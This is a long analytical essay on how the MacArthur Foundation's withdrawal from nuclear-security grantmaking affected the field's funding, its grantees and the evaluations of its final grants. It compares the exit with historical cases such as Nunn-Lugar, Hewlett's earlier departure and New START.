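In May 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and Temasek Trust, a philanthropic organization in Singapore, announced a Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy. The coalition promotes nuclear *energy* as a source of clean power, and its stated purpose includes nothing that would replace MacArthur's grants for reducing the risk of nuclear war. The announcement is easy to misread, especially because Founders Pledge is a member.

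If the other funders held steady and all of the consortium's money was additional, the field was probably still $5 million to $12 million a year short of its old level in 2025. The lower figure assumes that the consortium spent everything in one year, and the higher one that it spread the money over three. This is a rough estimate, and the yearly index totals above cannot test it because they end in 2021, when MacArthur was still making capstone grants. The forecasting question was to be settled with the index total for 2025. That total would be a much better measure of the loss, as long as funders had finished reporting their grants and it was not compared with a single unusual year such as 2018.

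### What a single grantee stood to lose

When a foundation that supplies a third of a field's money leaves, the effect on each group depends on how the foundation divided its grants. Suppose a field has ten organizations that spend $1 million each, and its largest funder gives $3 million in total. If that funder leaves, the field's total funding falls by 30 percent. If it had given each group $300,000, all ten have to shrink. If it had paid the full cost of three groups, those three may close while the other seven lose nothing.

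MacArthur's grants averaged about $200,000 a year for each of the 88 grantees, but some grantees depended on them much more than others. The Arms Control Association stood to lose up to a quarter of its budget, or about three full-time positions. MacArthur provided more than half of the annual funding for some other institutions or programs.

Toma mapped which foundations gave to which groups and found that MacArthur supported some of the field's largest organizations and some groups with few other major funders. Ruhl concluded from this map that all the organizations in MacArthur's "orbit" were at risk of running out of money. This goes too far if it includes the large groups, since many of them had other donors and could cut one program and keep the rest. The smaller ones were in more danger, but judging how exposed a particular group was would require its accounts as well as the map.

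Many grantees also lost MacArthur's support earlier than the program's closing date suggests. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* lists 14 final grants, worth over $6 million, in addition to 28 announced earlier. If each of those 42 grants went to a single organization, at least 46 of the 88 earlier grantees received no capstone grant. Their MacArthur funding ended with their existing grants, possibly well before 2024. Evaluators later asked some of these groups whether they had found other donors.

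### Dependence and quality

These figures are good evidence of dependence. An organization that gets half its income from one foundation can lose that money for reasons that have little to do with its work. This happened to the nuclear field twice in two years. MacArthur's reasons for leaving are disputed, but FTX's bankruptcy was unrelated to the quality of nuclear experts' work. It still removed about $10 million a year in expected funding, two thirds of what MacArthur had been giving.

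A change in funding is poor evidence of whether a field's work has got better or worse. According to the index, nuclear funding grew by 82 percent between 2016 and 2018, but that doesn't mean the research improved by the same amount.

Donors' choices might be some evidence of a group's quality, but they would be stronger evidence if donors made them independently. By Toma's account, nuclear funders have shared information and worked together for decades. Toma also describes funders who keep a favorite organization on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of habit, loyalty or concern for their own reputation. Such a group can have a steady income and achieve little, while a better one may close because its only donor changed priorities. Telling them apart requires reading their research, asking officials whether they used it, and checking whether the groups' warnings proved right.

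## What grantees said, and the evaluation of the last grants

Nuclear experts know things about their field that funding totals don't show, such as which colleagues are looking for other jobs and which groups repeat one another's work. Many commented publicly on MacArthur's departure, although most of those worked for a group that was losing funding. From 2022 to 2024, the foundation's consultants interviewed 68 people about the last grants and the state of the field.

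### Reactions to the exit

The news reached a wider audience in July 2021, when Politico published an article by Bryan Bender whose headline began with a quote from Joan Rohlfing, "A big blow." The Arms Control Association repeated the quote that week, along with her view that the field needed more money for new ideas. She later predicted painful staff cuts and some closures.

Two grantees used the article to raise money. Daryl Kimball wrote that the Arms Control Association had a good plan for replacing its grant, then asked readers to help. John Tierney sent a similar appeal to supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that informs Congress and the public. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, called the decision "misguided and short-sighted" and disclosed that his center would lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million. The grant was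 the center's largest and made up about 28 percent of its budget.

Appeals like this have to alarm donors without making them think the organization is doomed. In February 2024, Tierney told Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, that the center was "very stable" and would adjust. The center may have replaced most of the money by then, or he may have had less reason to sound worried to a trade publication than to donors. The dollar figures in his letter are more useful evidence because anyone can check them against the center's accounts.

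Michael Krepon ended his article by calling for a much larger donor to "place a big bet on avoiding nuclear war." He argued that the world now had four pairs of rival nuclear powers, three of which had never negotiated arms control. He was open about his own interest, writing that people like him could not have made a career of this work without MacArthur and a few other funders. His argument shows that there was plenty left to do, but it is less clear that the existing groups were the right ones to do it. Krepon thought the new rivalries called for a "Big Rethink," since most of the field's experience came from one pair of countries.

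Vox covered the exit in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Toma quotes the phrase "the worst possible time" from the press coverage. An opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that year, *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger and Grant Makers Need to*, also called the exit a huge blow. It put MacArthur's share of the previous year's nuclear funding at nearly 60 percent, but averages over longer periods are about a third.

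The complaint about timing is partly fair, because useful work is more valuable in a dangerous period. But the danger doesn't show that the work is useful. Krepon at least argued that the field was useful, citing its record during the Cold War.

In 2024, Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur's exit "will prove and is proving disruptive." She was also grateful for three years' notice, and said that interest among readers under 35 was growing fast. Her organization was one of the luckier ones because it was among six that shared $9.6 million of MacArthur's last grants, as Yue (2022) reported in the *Bulletin*.

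Emma Belcher, who had run MacArthur's program before moving to Ploughshares, called the exit a setback for the field and for the people affected. But she blamed MacArthur less than the shortage of nuclear funders, and she expected the field's health to improve as groups collaborated more. Ploughshares had received one of MacArthur's last grants and stood to become a more important funder once MacArthur left, so her optimism fits its interests, though it may be sincere.

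### Hopes for a shake-up

Some people thought the loss might do the field good. Toma expected many experts to leave, but wrote that funders and grantees could use the exit to reshape the field. By her account, the field had changed little since the Nuclear Freeze, a mass campaign of the 1980s to stop the arms race, and still consisted of a few poorly funded grassroots groups, a small number of research centers and a handful of donors.

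Toma, who had once closed an organization herself, suggested that some organizations should merge or close. Two advocacy groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were already about to merge when she wrote in June 2022. Her list of the most creative groups included the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Ploughshares, which dates from 1981, so she was not simply asking for younger groups to replace older ones.

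Others doubted the field's methods more than its organizations. The opinion writer in The Hill who guessed that MacArthur had lost faith in step-by-step arms control seemed to think this would be justified. Some of the people MacArthur's consultants interviewed also hoped a shake-up would help the field, while others feared it would lead to fewer organizations and less innovation.

A shake-up helps if weak groups close and their money goes to better ones. But MacArthur took its money out of the field, so closing a weak group that had depended on it freed nothing for other groups. Toma was counting on new donors to fund a better field, and the largest of them collapsed with FTX five months after she wrote.

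The cuts would also have to fall on the weakest groups, but the groups most exposed were those with few other donors. Some of them may have deserved to close, though a new organization with an unusual idea is also likely to have only one large donor.

### How ORS Impact evaluated the capstone

ORS Impact, which had evaluated the Big Bet, also evaluated the capstone, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The firm already knew the field well, but it was working for the same client and evaluating grants that followed from a decision its own report had helped bring about.

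ORS Impact held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, 32 with grantees and 30 with outsiders. This was a better balance than in 2020, when more than two thirds of the interviews were with grantees and congressional fellows. The MacArthur Foundation describes the outsiders as people such as nuclear experts and funders, and does not mention government officials. If ORS Impact interviewed few or no officials, it had little way of learning whether anyone in power had used the grantees' work.

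The consultants also read grant reports and publications, and listed the grantees' publications and events to see how often certain themes came up. They then rated progress towards each goal as MacArthur's nuclear staff had originally defined it.

ORS Impact's evidence had two gaps that matter for judging the exit. The first is that it covered nearly $26 million in grants under the capstone's four aims but left out about $4 million in other grants, as well as five organizations that received their money late. The omitted $4 million probably included the $2.6 million in final grants to organizations from the old program that MacArthur announced with the first capstone awards. So the evaluation concentrated on groups that MacArthur had chosen to strengthen and largely missed those it was letting go.

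MacArthur now counts 52 capstone grants and investments, ten more than it had announced. Even if each went to a different one of the original 88 grantees, the evaluation left out at least 36 groups that had lost MacArthur's support and received no capstone grant.

The other gap is timing. The interviews ended in July 2024, just as the last funded projects were due to finish, so most capstone grantees described working without MacArthur's funding before they had done it.

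### Four aims and their ratings

| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Develop alternatives to deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Support anchor organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

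The ratings are easy to misread because "some" progress is a worse mark than "mixed" on the scale, which runs from no progress to some, mixed and good. Two of the four aims received "some," the second-lowest mark. The foundation's own list of findings includes a success under every aim but omits the ratings.

The first aim was to make the field more varied in age, sex, race, nationality and academic background. The initial grants went to Girl Security, Ploughshares, the Truman Center and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Several grantees described former participants who had spoken at events, published articles or found jobs in the field. ORS Impact called these stories anecdotal. It also counted 63 policies and practices for diversity, equity and inclusion among the grantees, 33 of them new since the capstone began. That count shows effort, but not whether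 the policies led to any hiring.

A few grantees had noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, and they blamed limited funding and poor working conditions. Only a few people reported this, and ORS Impact published no figures on departures, so it may not hold for the whole field. But it is what one would expect when budgets shrink, because newcomers tend to have the least secure jobs. It also counts against the hope that a funding cut would shake up the field, because if newcomers leave first, the people who were already running the field make up a larger share of those who remain.

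Deterrence theory holds that a country will not attack if it expects a devastating nuclear response. MacArthur wanted research that would challenge and ultimately replace this theory as the main way of thinking about nuclear strategy. The first three recipients were the British research institute Chatham House, Harvard's Managing the Atom project, and a project called Horizon 2045.

The grantees built a research network, started new projects and helped create one new organization. Much of the scholarship was unfinished when the evaluation ended. Grantees and experts said that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed, and the consultants at ORS Impact found opinion about it more polarized than ever. The consultants acknowledged that two years was a short time to produce much rigorous research.

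The low mark is therefore weak evidence about the ideas. Lakatos thought a new programme might need decades, and MacArthur wanted the beginnings of one within a single grant. A better test would be whether the researchers had made any claim that supporters of deterrence reject and that could be checked against later events, such as a claim about when leaders back down in a crisis. The consultants instead reported who had joined the discussion and how much interest it had attracted. They attributed some of that interest to the worsening international situation.

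**Nuclear power and climate.** More reactors could mean lower carbon emissions but also more nuclear material and more countries able to handle it. MacArthur paid groups such as Third Way and the Good Energy Collective to bring together people worried about climate and people worried about proliferation. The grantees learned more about what each side wanted, which helped them start conversations, but the two sides still distrusted each other. MacArthur also hoped that the United States could set safety and security standards in the export market before Russia or China did, but American companies were still far from leading that market.

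ORS Impact also reported growing acceptance of nuclear power, especially after the invasion of Ukraine. The war, which disrupted energy supplies, is a likelier cause than $3.1 million in grants. The program had hoped to convince funders that proliferation belonged in any discussion of nuclear power, but many environmental funders still opposed nuclear energy altogether. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Plea to Philanthropy* named only three other American funders of work on both nuclear power and climate, including Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy. The Rockefeller Foundation's coalition for nuclear energy shows that donors have since become more interested. A good test of the argument MacArthur's grantees had been making would be whether these donors spend anything on proliferation risks.

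**Anchor organizations.** MacArthur gave half of the money covered by the evaluation to ten organizations it considered essential to the field, about $1.3 million each, to spend as they liked. All ten tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half, presumably four, found some replacement funding. ORS Impact did not publish the amounts, so a small grant might count. Most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. A couple thought that their organization or the field was in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident.

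Oddly, this aim received the best rating. The evaluators looked at whether grantees were becoming financially secure and replacing MacArthur's money, and more than half had replaced none of it. They also looked at whether grantees stayed on good terms with MacArthur, and nearly all were grateful for the flexible grants. MacArthur's stated goal was to "offer flexible support," which it could achieve by sending the money. An outsider who cared only about the organizations' survival would probably have given a lower rating.

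### The state of the field in 2024

ORS Impact also judged the field as a whole, using the Strong Field Framework and the Two Loops model. It found one main strength, a "vast knowledge base" that nuclear experts had built through their articles, reports and events.

That praise is weaker than it sounds because it is mostly about quantity. The published findings don't show how often the experts were right or whether later research corrected earlier work.

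The weaknesses were more specific:

- The field had no shared identity. Most anchor organizations worked separately and concentrated on arms control and disarmament, while small newer groups focused on climate change and on diversity.
- The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves.
- The field had not built public support that could put political pressure behind its proposals.
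- There would be much less money after MacArthur left.

Some of these findings may describe MacArthur as much as the field. The division between established arms control groups and newer ones working on climate and diversity closely matches the capstone's aims, and most of the grantees the consultants interviewed had received money for one of those aims. Interviews with groups that held different grants might have revealed different divisions. The lack of public support also partly reflects the foundation's choice to leave public campaigns out of the Big Bet.

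The finding about leadership is easier to confirm from outside, at least in single cases. William Potter founded the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research and training center in Monterey, California. He was still its director 37 years later, in September 2026, when he wrote *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter* (Potter, 2026). He calls the center the largest nongovernmental organization of its kind in the world, so his long tenure has hardly stopped it from growing, but a young expert who hoped to run it would have had to wait decades.

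ORS Impact, using the Two Loops model, concluded that some of the old system was in transition or even in decline and that its replacement had not yet fully arrived. That is plausible, but an evaluator could have said much the same about the field in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up.

The 2024 findings match those of 2020 on several points, including poor coordination and the difficulty of bringing in new people. This is some reason to believe them, but the evidence would be stronger if a different firm had reached the same conclusions for a client with no grants in the field.

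### What the staff learned about ending a program

MacArthur's nuclear staff gave ORS Impact three lessons:

1. Plan the end of a program from the start, and communicate about it clearly.
2. Involve the people who do the work more deeply in deciding what to fund.
3. Keep the remaining foundations coordinated around common objectives.

The first is close to an admission by the staff that Nuclear Challenges had lacked a concrete plan for its end, even though it had a time limit from the beginning. Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that he had not expected the exit and did not think anyone he knew in the field had either. MacArthur's message also seems to have been unclear. The foundation emailed grantees in February 2021, but Tierney wrote that his contacts told him of the decision in late spring. He may have been thinking of a later conversation, since staff spent weeks on calls with grantees,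 or he may have read the email and not realized that all the nuclear grants were ending.

Grantees praised other parts of the exit, including the training MacArthur offered and its conversations with other donors on their behalf. Inside Philanthropy reported in 2024 that those conversations had already produced new support in criminal justice and climate, two fields with many more funders, but it named no such success for nuclear work.

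The third lesson has a drawback that the staff did not discuss. Coordinated funders are less likely to fund the same work twice, but more likely to reject the same applicants. A group with an unpopular idea needs only one donor who disagrees with the rest, and in a field with so few donors, agreement among them could leave it with no willing funder.

### What became of former grantees

One of the anchor organizations, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, is closing, though not necessarily because of MacArthur's exit. The institute was a graduate school in Monterey that trained many nonproliferation specialists. In August 2025 Middlebury, the Vermont college that owned it, decided to end all of the institute's in-person programs and two online ones. There were layoffs by that December, Monterey County Weekly (2025) reported. In April 2026 the college decided to end the remaining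 online degrees too.

The Middlebury institute's problems had little to do with nuclear philanthropy. Higher Ed Dive's *Soka University of America moves to acquire Middlebury College’s international studies institute* reports that college leaders blamed 15 years of unsteady enrollment and a steep fall after the pandemic. The institute had 526 students in fall 2024, almost a quarter fewer than five years before, and it had been running significant deficits. It also taught translation and other subjects that MacArthur's nuclear program had no reason to support. A larger nuclear grant might have helped a little, but it would not have restored enrollment.

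The parts most relevant to nuclear weapons have survived. Potter's center stays with Middlebury. It has offices in Monterey, Washington and Vienna, and opened another on the college's Vermont campus in September 2026. Soka University of America (2026) has taken over the Monterey campus and will continue the master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. It aims to complete the transition for the 2027 academic year. Middlebury had stopped admitting students before then, so the field has probably lost at least part of one year's new graduates.

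In September 2026, Stanford's CISAC (2026) announced the arrival of two nuclear scholars, Jeffrey Lewis and Or Rabinowitz. These hires may not mean that the field has grown. Lewis had been a professor at the James Martin Center in 2021, and if he moved straight from there, one former grantee gained an expert whom another lost. Still, he remained in the field, and researchers who move between nuclear centers do not add to the brain drain that Toma had feared.

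The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another anchor organization, also appears secure. (It is separate from Carnegie Corporation of New York, the funder.) Its departing president called it "financially healthy" in the Endowment's *Tino Cuéllar to Step Down as Carnegie Endowment President in July 2026* (2026). Departing presidents usually say this, but the Endowment had also opened offices in Singapore and California and started new programs on climate and global order, which would be hard to do without money. Cuéllar also helped lead a task force on nuclear proliferation. None of this shows whether the Endowment employs as many nuclear experts as it did in 2020, because a large institution can prosper while one of its programs shrinks.

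Smaller groups are a harder test. Tierney's center was still publishing articles on nuclear policy and taking interns in November 2026, more than five years after he announced the loss of its largest grant, and Ploughshares was asking for donations that month. Survival is a low standard, though, since a group can lose a third of its staff and still update its website often.

These organizations are also a poor sample, because most are large, old or attached to a university, and such organizations were the most likely to survive. A three-person project that lost its only major donor might have closed without an announcement. The evidence does weigh against the grantees' worst fear, that the field's central institutions would collapse. It is much less useful for judging Rohlfing's milder prediction of staff cuts and some closures.

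Any cuts after January 2025 may have a cause other than MacArthur's exit. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *New Study Finds Nonprofits Face Existential Crisis Due to Trump Administration's Attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 380 leaders of American nonprofits that receive foundation money. They reported more difficulty raising funds from government and foundations since the administration began to freeze and cancel federal grants, and some had cut staff or programs. The survey covered nonprofits in general, so it does not show how much nuclear groups were affected. But a nuclear group that laid off staff in 2025 might have done so even if MacArthur had stayed.

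The best period for isolating MacArthur's effect is therefore short, from the end of the last projects in mid-2024 to January 2025, and even then some groups would have been spending reserves. A longer comparison would need a control group. American nonprofits publish their income and staff numbers in their tax filings, so a researcher could compare former grantees that had relied heavily on MacArthur with similar groups that had not. If, for example, the dependent groups shrank by 20 percent between 2020 and 2026 and the others by 12 percent, the difference of 8 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the harm.

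An estimate of the damage based on former grantees' filings would probably be too low. After MacArthur left, those grantees had to compete for the same few donors as everyone else, so some of the damage would fall on groups that had never received MacArthur's money. The filings would also miss many university centers, whose accounts are part of the university's. For those, someone would have to compare old staff lists with new ones and find out where the missing people went.

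## Historical cases: earlier successes, an earlier exit and events since 2021

Tax filings could show how much MacArthur's exit hurt its grantees, but not whether leaving was a mistake. The foundation ended its program because the goal was not in sight. Whether funders should leave for that reason depends on how often nuclear goals that looked out of reach have suddenly become achievable. The best-known case is from 1991, after foundations had funded the relevant research for years.

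### The Nunn-Lugar program

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Congress passed a law that let the Pentagon spend $500 million to help secure and destroy them. The program became known as Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and later as Cooperative Threat Reduction. By the end of 2009 it had eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

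*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) compares participants' memoirs with later histories to see how much credit foundations deserve. Carnegie Corporation began a program called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, a year before MacArthur entered the field. Between 1984 and 1989 MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the last for $5 million over five years. With money from both foundations, scholars at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford developed an approach they called *cooperative security*, in which rivals help each other guard and reduce their most dangerous weapons. The foundations also paid for seminars where scholars got to know members of Congress.

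After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Nunn met the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and came home worried about who would control the weapons. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defense money for humanitarian aid and for securing the arsenal. Many of their colleagues saw this as foreign aid, the White House gave little support, and the two withdrew the plan in mid-November.

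Six days later David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Nunn and Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard, whose team had just finished a study of what might happen to Soviet weapons if the state broke up. Carter briefed the senators, then stayed behind with three of their aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the new bill by 86 votes to 8. Carter's memoir dates the vote to November 28, but a history from the National Defense University gives November 25, which is more likely because, according to another history, Congress finished the bill on November 26.

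The two bills allow a rare comparison because the same senators considered similar proposals about two weeks apart, but more than the briefing changed between them. Lugar's support made the second bill bipartisan, and its sponsors presented it as protection for Americans instead of aid to an old enemy. Soviet officials were also in Washington asking for help. One of them, a deputy minister of atomic energy, had warned a group of senators in late October, before the first bill failed, so his warning alone was not enough.

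Nunn had been worried about the weapons before he saw Carter's study, and his staff were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed such a law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed probably mattered, because Congress was about to break for the year, and by the time it returned the Soviet Union no longer existed. It is harder to say how much a delay of a few months would have mattered, since the law only gave the Pentagon permission to spend the money.

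The case for crediting foundations is therefore fairly good on timing and weaker on the original idea. It is also stronger for Carnegie than for MacArthur, because Carnegie funded the Harvard study and its president arranged the meeting, while MacArthur's main contribution was the earlier work at Brookings. Soskis left open whether the universities would have paid for the research themselves. Many of the accounts come from participants or from Carnegie itself, and neither had much reason to play down the experts' role.

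### What an evaluator would have seen in the 1980s

If a foundation had started a five-year nuclear bet in 1981 and hired evaluators at the end of 1985, the evaluators would have found a hostile political environment. The Soviet Union had walked out of missile talks in late 1983 and returned only in March 1985. The last treaty on long-range weapons dated from 1979, and the Senate had never approved it. The grantees could have pointed to books, fellowships and friendly meetings with Soviet scientists, much as MacArthur's grantees could in 2020. The evaluators would probably not have reported a line of sight to a treaty. Under MacArthur's rule, the foundation would then have left in 1986, a year before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles.

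MacArthur's own program reached its fifth year in 1989. An evaluation then would have been more optimistic because relations between Washington and Moscow had improved so much, but nobody could have predicted Nunn-Lugar. A theory of change from 1984 would hardly have included helping the Soviet Union guard its warheads while it collapsed. Line of sight can only test goals that someone has thought of. The most useful thing the grants produced was a group of experts who understood Soviet weapons and whom two senators already knew.

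This makes the rule look bad, but historians of philanthropy study Nunn-Lugar because it turned out well. Foundations paid for a lot of other nuclear research in the 1980s. Some of it must have been just as careful and never found a use, and a fair test of the rule would have to include those projects too. Nunn-Lugar shows that five poor years can come before a great success, but not how often they do.

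### Counting the openings

A better guide is the number of times politics made a nuclear agreement possible. One workable rule is to count a policy window whenever an American president and the leader of a country whose nuclear weapons or program the United States wants to limit both publicly commit to new limits. Commitments made in the same run of talks count as one window. By this rule, there were seven windows from 1984 to 2020.

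| Year | Leaders | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Treaties on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and long-range weapons (1991) |
| 1991 | George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev | Withdrawal of many short-range weapons; Nunn-Lugar |
| 1997 | Clinton and Yeltsin | No new treaty on warheads; the plutonium agreement of 2000 |
| 2001 | George W. Bush and Putin | A short treaty on deployed warheads (2002) |
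| 2009 | Obama and Medvedev | New START (2010) |
| 2013 | Obama and Rouhani | The Iran nuclear agreement (2015) |
| 2018 | Trump and Kim | No agreed limits |

Seven openings in 37 years is a rate of about 19 percent a year, or about one every five years. At that rate, a field in the earlier probability example that had gone five years without an agreement would have a 26 percent chance of being capable, which is between the example's two answers.

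The rate is very rough. A looser rule that included talks between officials would add at least North Korea in 1994 and 2003, the test ban treaty of 1996, and Libya's decision to give up its weapons program in 2003. That makes 11 openings, or 30 percent a year. Someone who thought only 1985, 1991 and 2009 mattered would get 8 percent. Even if everyone accepted the list of seven, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 35 percent, because there are so few events. The historical record therefore doesn't narrow the disagreement much.

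Hindsight probably distorts the list as well. The promise Obama and Medvedev made in 2009 is easier to remember than a summit statement that led nowhere, because a treaty followed it. The rule also misses chances that no leader took. If a Russian government of the 1990s would have accepted deeper cuts but nobody in Washington proposed them, that was also an opening, and it would count against the experts who failed to notice it. Both errors make the list understate how often openings occurred and overstate the share that ended well.

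The experts may also have affected the openings themselves. Carnegie, MacArthur and the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation supported a group of American and Soviet scientists. Soskis quotes a former Carnegie program officer who said the group served as a brain trust to Gorbachev. If their advice made him more willing to negotiate, the opening of the late 1980s was not pure luck.

One of the seven openings in the table, the 2018 Singapore summit, fell within the Big Bet's five years. Its failure counts slightly against the grantees who had supported dialogue with North Korea. More importantly, none of the seven openings produced a global agreement on weapons-usable material. Agreements on warheads, missiles or one country's program came every few years, so the record is a much stronger reason to give up on MacArthur's particular goal than to give up on nuclear policy.

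### Rare successes and the excuse they provide

Defenders of nuclear philanthropy sometimes compare it to investing in start-ups, where most investments lose money and a few pay for the rest. On this view, funding experts through quiet years is worthwhile because they are ready when an opening comes. The natural example is Nunn-Lugar, whose initial $500 million was more than MacArthur had spent on all its peace and security work by the time the Big Bet began, ignoring inflation.

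The argument can be written as a simple condition. Continuing is worth the money if

p × s × V > C

where p is the yearly chance of an opening, s is how much the grants raise the chance of success when one comes, V is the value of that success, and C is the yearly cost. MacArthur's grants cost about $17.5 million a year. If p is 19 percent and the grants raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, a success has to be worth about $1.8 billion. The American government spends that much on nuclear weapons in 11 days, so a serious reduction in the risk of nuclear war would easily qualify.

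The result depends almost entirely on s, the amount by which the grants raise the chance of success, which nobody knows. If they raise it by only a tenth of a percentage point, a success has to be worth $92 billion to justify them. That might still be reasonable for avoiding a nuclear war, but most agreements reduce the risk of one only slightly. Arms Control Wonk (2012) listed the great cuts in arsenals and the rarity of nuclear tests as remarkable results, but added that they had many causes besides philanthropy.

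The list of successes is also open to dispute. Open Philanthropy's record of a 2014 conversation with Carl Robichaud, then at Carnegie, lists the theory of deterrence among the advances that philanthropy had influenced. In 2021 MacArthur began paying researchers to replace that theory. A donor could count the theory as the biggest success or as a harm, depending on whether they think deterrence has kept the peace or endangers everyone.

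Something similar has happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was adopted at the United Nations in 2017 after years of campaigning by nongovernmental groups. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. In *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Onderco (2025) drew on more than 40 interviews with campaigners, scholars and funders. He found that people connected with the ban treaty were delighted with their impact, while many American and western European experts, who cared more about agreements such as New START, were disappointed. His own answer to whether such groups reduce the risk of nuclear use was "not really," although he thought they had built networks and brought in new people. Carnegie, which paid for the study, also funds many such groups and would probably have preferred a more favorable answer.

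The strongest objection to waiting for rare successes is that it can excuse any failure. A foundation whose grantees achieve nothing for 20 years can always reply that the big success is still to come. To rule this out, the foundation would have to define in advance what counts as an opening and check after each one whether officials had used the grantees' work. Suppose good experts are useful in half of all openings. The chance that they would be useless in three in a row is then only one in eight, so three failures would be a fair reason to leave. But with one opening every five years or so, that would take about 16 years. Few foundation boards would wait that long, and MacArthur's Big Bet was never meant to run that long.

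The field had not failed by this test when MacArthur left. Experts had been useful in 1991, and evaluators credited them with helping to win approval of New START in 2010 and with some influence on the talks with Iran. Singapore was one failure. The evidence that outside groups made a difference on New START is weak, because most of it comes from an evaluation of another foundation that had funded them.

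### The Hewlett Foundation's earlier exit

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, ran its Nuclear Security Initiative from 2008 to 2014. It entered the field because an opportunity for progress seemed to be emerging. In 2007 four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Obama won the presidency the next year. Hewlett meant the initiative to be temporary but set no end date at the start, and extended it in 2011.

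Hewlett's broad goals were stable relations among the main nuclear powers, careful development of nuclear energy, and better international rules. Under these goals it set more than 100 specific policy targets, from American approval of the test ban treaty to agreements within NATO, which was a lot for a program that spent about $3.5 million a year.

| | Hewlett | MacArthur's Big Bet |
|---|---|---|
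| Grants counted | 2008–2014 | October 2014–June 2020 |
| Number of grants | 128 | 228 |
| Total | $24.7 million | $100.8 million |
| Evaluators' interviews | 35 | 146 |
| Main question for the evaluators | Where did the grants make a difference? | Is the plan on course for its goals? |

In its 2015 evaluation, ORS Impact gave Hewlett considerable credit for changing how nuclear groups worked. Many had previously published reports whether or not anyone in government was considering the issue. Hewlett paid for advocacy, communications training and coordination as well as research. Its grants allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the 2010 campaign for New START. One grantee used Hewlett's money to pay a half-time communications employee, who recruited new organizations to the campaign.

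It is less clear that the campaign decided the outcome. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the 65 needed, so the campaign was decisive only if it won over at least seven senators. ORS Impact interviewed grantees, funders, Hewlett's staff and advisers, and outside experts, and its published breakdown of interviewees lists no senators. The interviewees agreed that approval had been uncertain, but most had reason to think their work mattered.

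Hewlett's other clear success was a code of conduct that the Carnegie Endowment developed, with Hewlett's support, for companies that sell nuclear reactors. Grantees also built up small groups of experts in Turkey and Brazil, where there had been hardly any. Program officers judged that more than 80 percent of grants had met their targets. ORS Impact was rightly wary of that figure, because it came from reports by grantees who might have lost funding if they admitted failure.

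ORS Impact mainly criticized Hewlett for concentrating too much on final results. Staff kept approval of the test ban treaty as a target after the political opportunity had passed, when they could have asked what to prepare for the next one. Grantees told the evaluators that work on relations with China had stalled. When the evaluators asked further, they learned that the two sides had made progress towards a common vocabulary for nuclear issues, which nobody had thought to call a result.

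MacArthur later asked ORS Impact a different question from Hewlett's. If the firm had asked Hewlett's question in 2020, its report could have opened with Japan's plutonium and the new laws in Congress, and it would have described a modest success. If the firm had asked MacArthur's question in 2015, it would have found more than 100 targets, few of them within reach. Much of the difference between the two verdicts therefore comes from the clients' questions, and neither verdict is a good measure of whether nuclear experts got better or worse at their work between 2014 and 2020.

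The other funders found Hewlett's exit abrupt and opaque. They had spent years sharing plans with Hewlett's staff, and one complained that Hewlett should have involved them before deciding to leave. MacArthur handled its exit better, giving three years' notice and a final round of grants. But Hewlett's departure was much easier for the field to absorb, because MacArthur was about to launch a program five times as large.

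The reason for Hewlett's exit is uncertain. Onderco writes that both Hewlett and MacArthur left for lack of measurable progress towards policy goals, but cites no source. The 2015 evaluation does not give this reason. It describes the initiative as one Hewlett had always meant to end, and reports that funders understood Hewlett wanted to pursue other priorities. This disagreement is a reason for caution in using past exits as evidence, because later writers can easily present a planned ending as a judgment on the field.

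Onderco also describes two earlier exits that fit MacArthur's rule more closely. In the 1990s the Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation stopped funding nuclear security because they saw few opportunities for grants to change policy. The W. Alton Jones Foundation had helped pay for the early work on cooperative security, so it left after one of the field's greatest successes. Neither foundation supported the later campaign for New START. Their absence is some evidence against the rule, but their money may have done more good elsewhere, and the campaign found other donors.

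### New START and arms control since 2021

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021, and within weeks of taking office Biden agreed with Putin to extend it for five years. In the same month, MacArthur told its grantees that it was leaving.

The extension is weak evidence that MacArthur's decision was wrong, although the coincidence is awkward because its staff had doubted that Biden's victory would make enough difference. Both governments already wanted the extension, and it needed no new Senate vote. The treaty also did nothing about weapons-usable material, so extending it did not advance the Big Bet's goal. At most, the extension showed that a field with broader goals still had something to protect.

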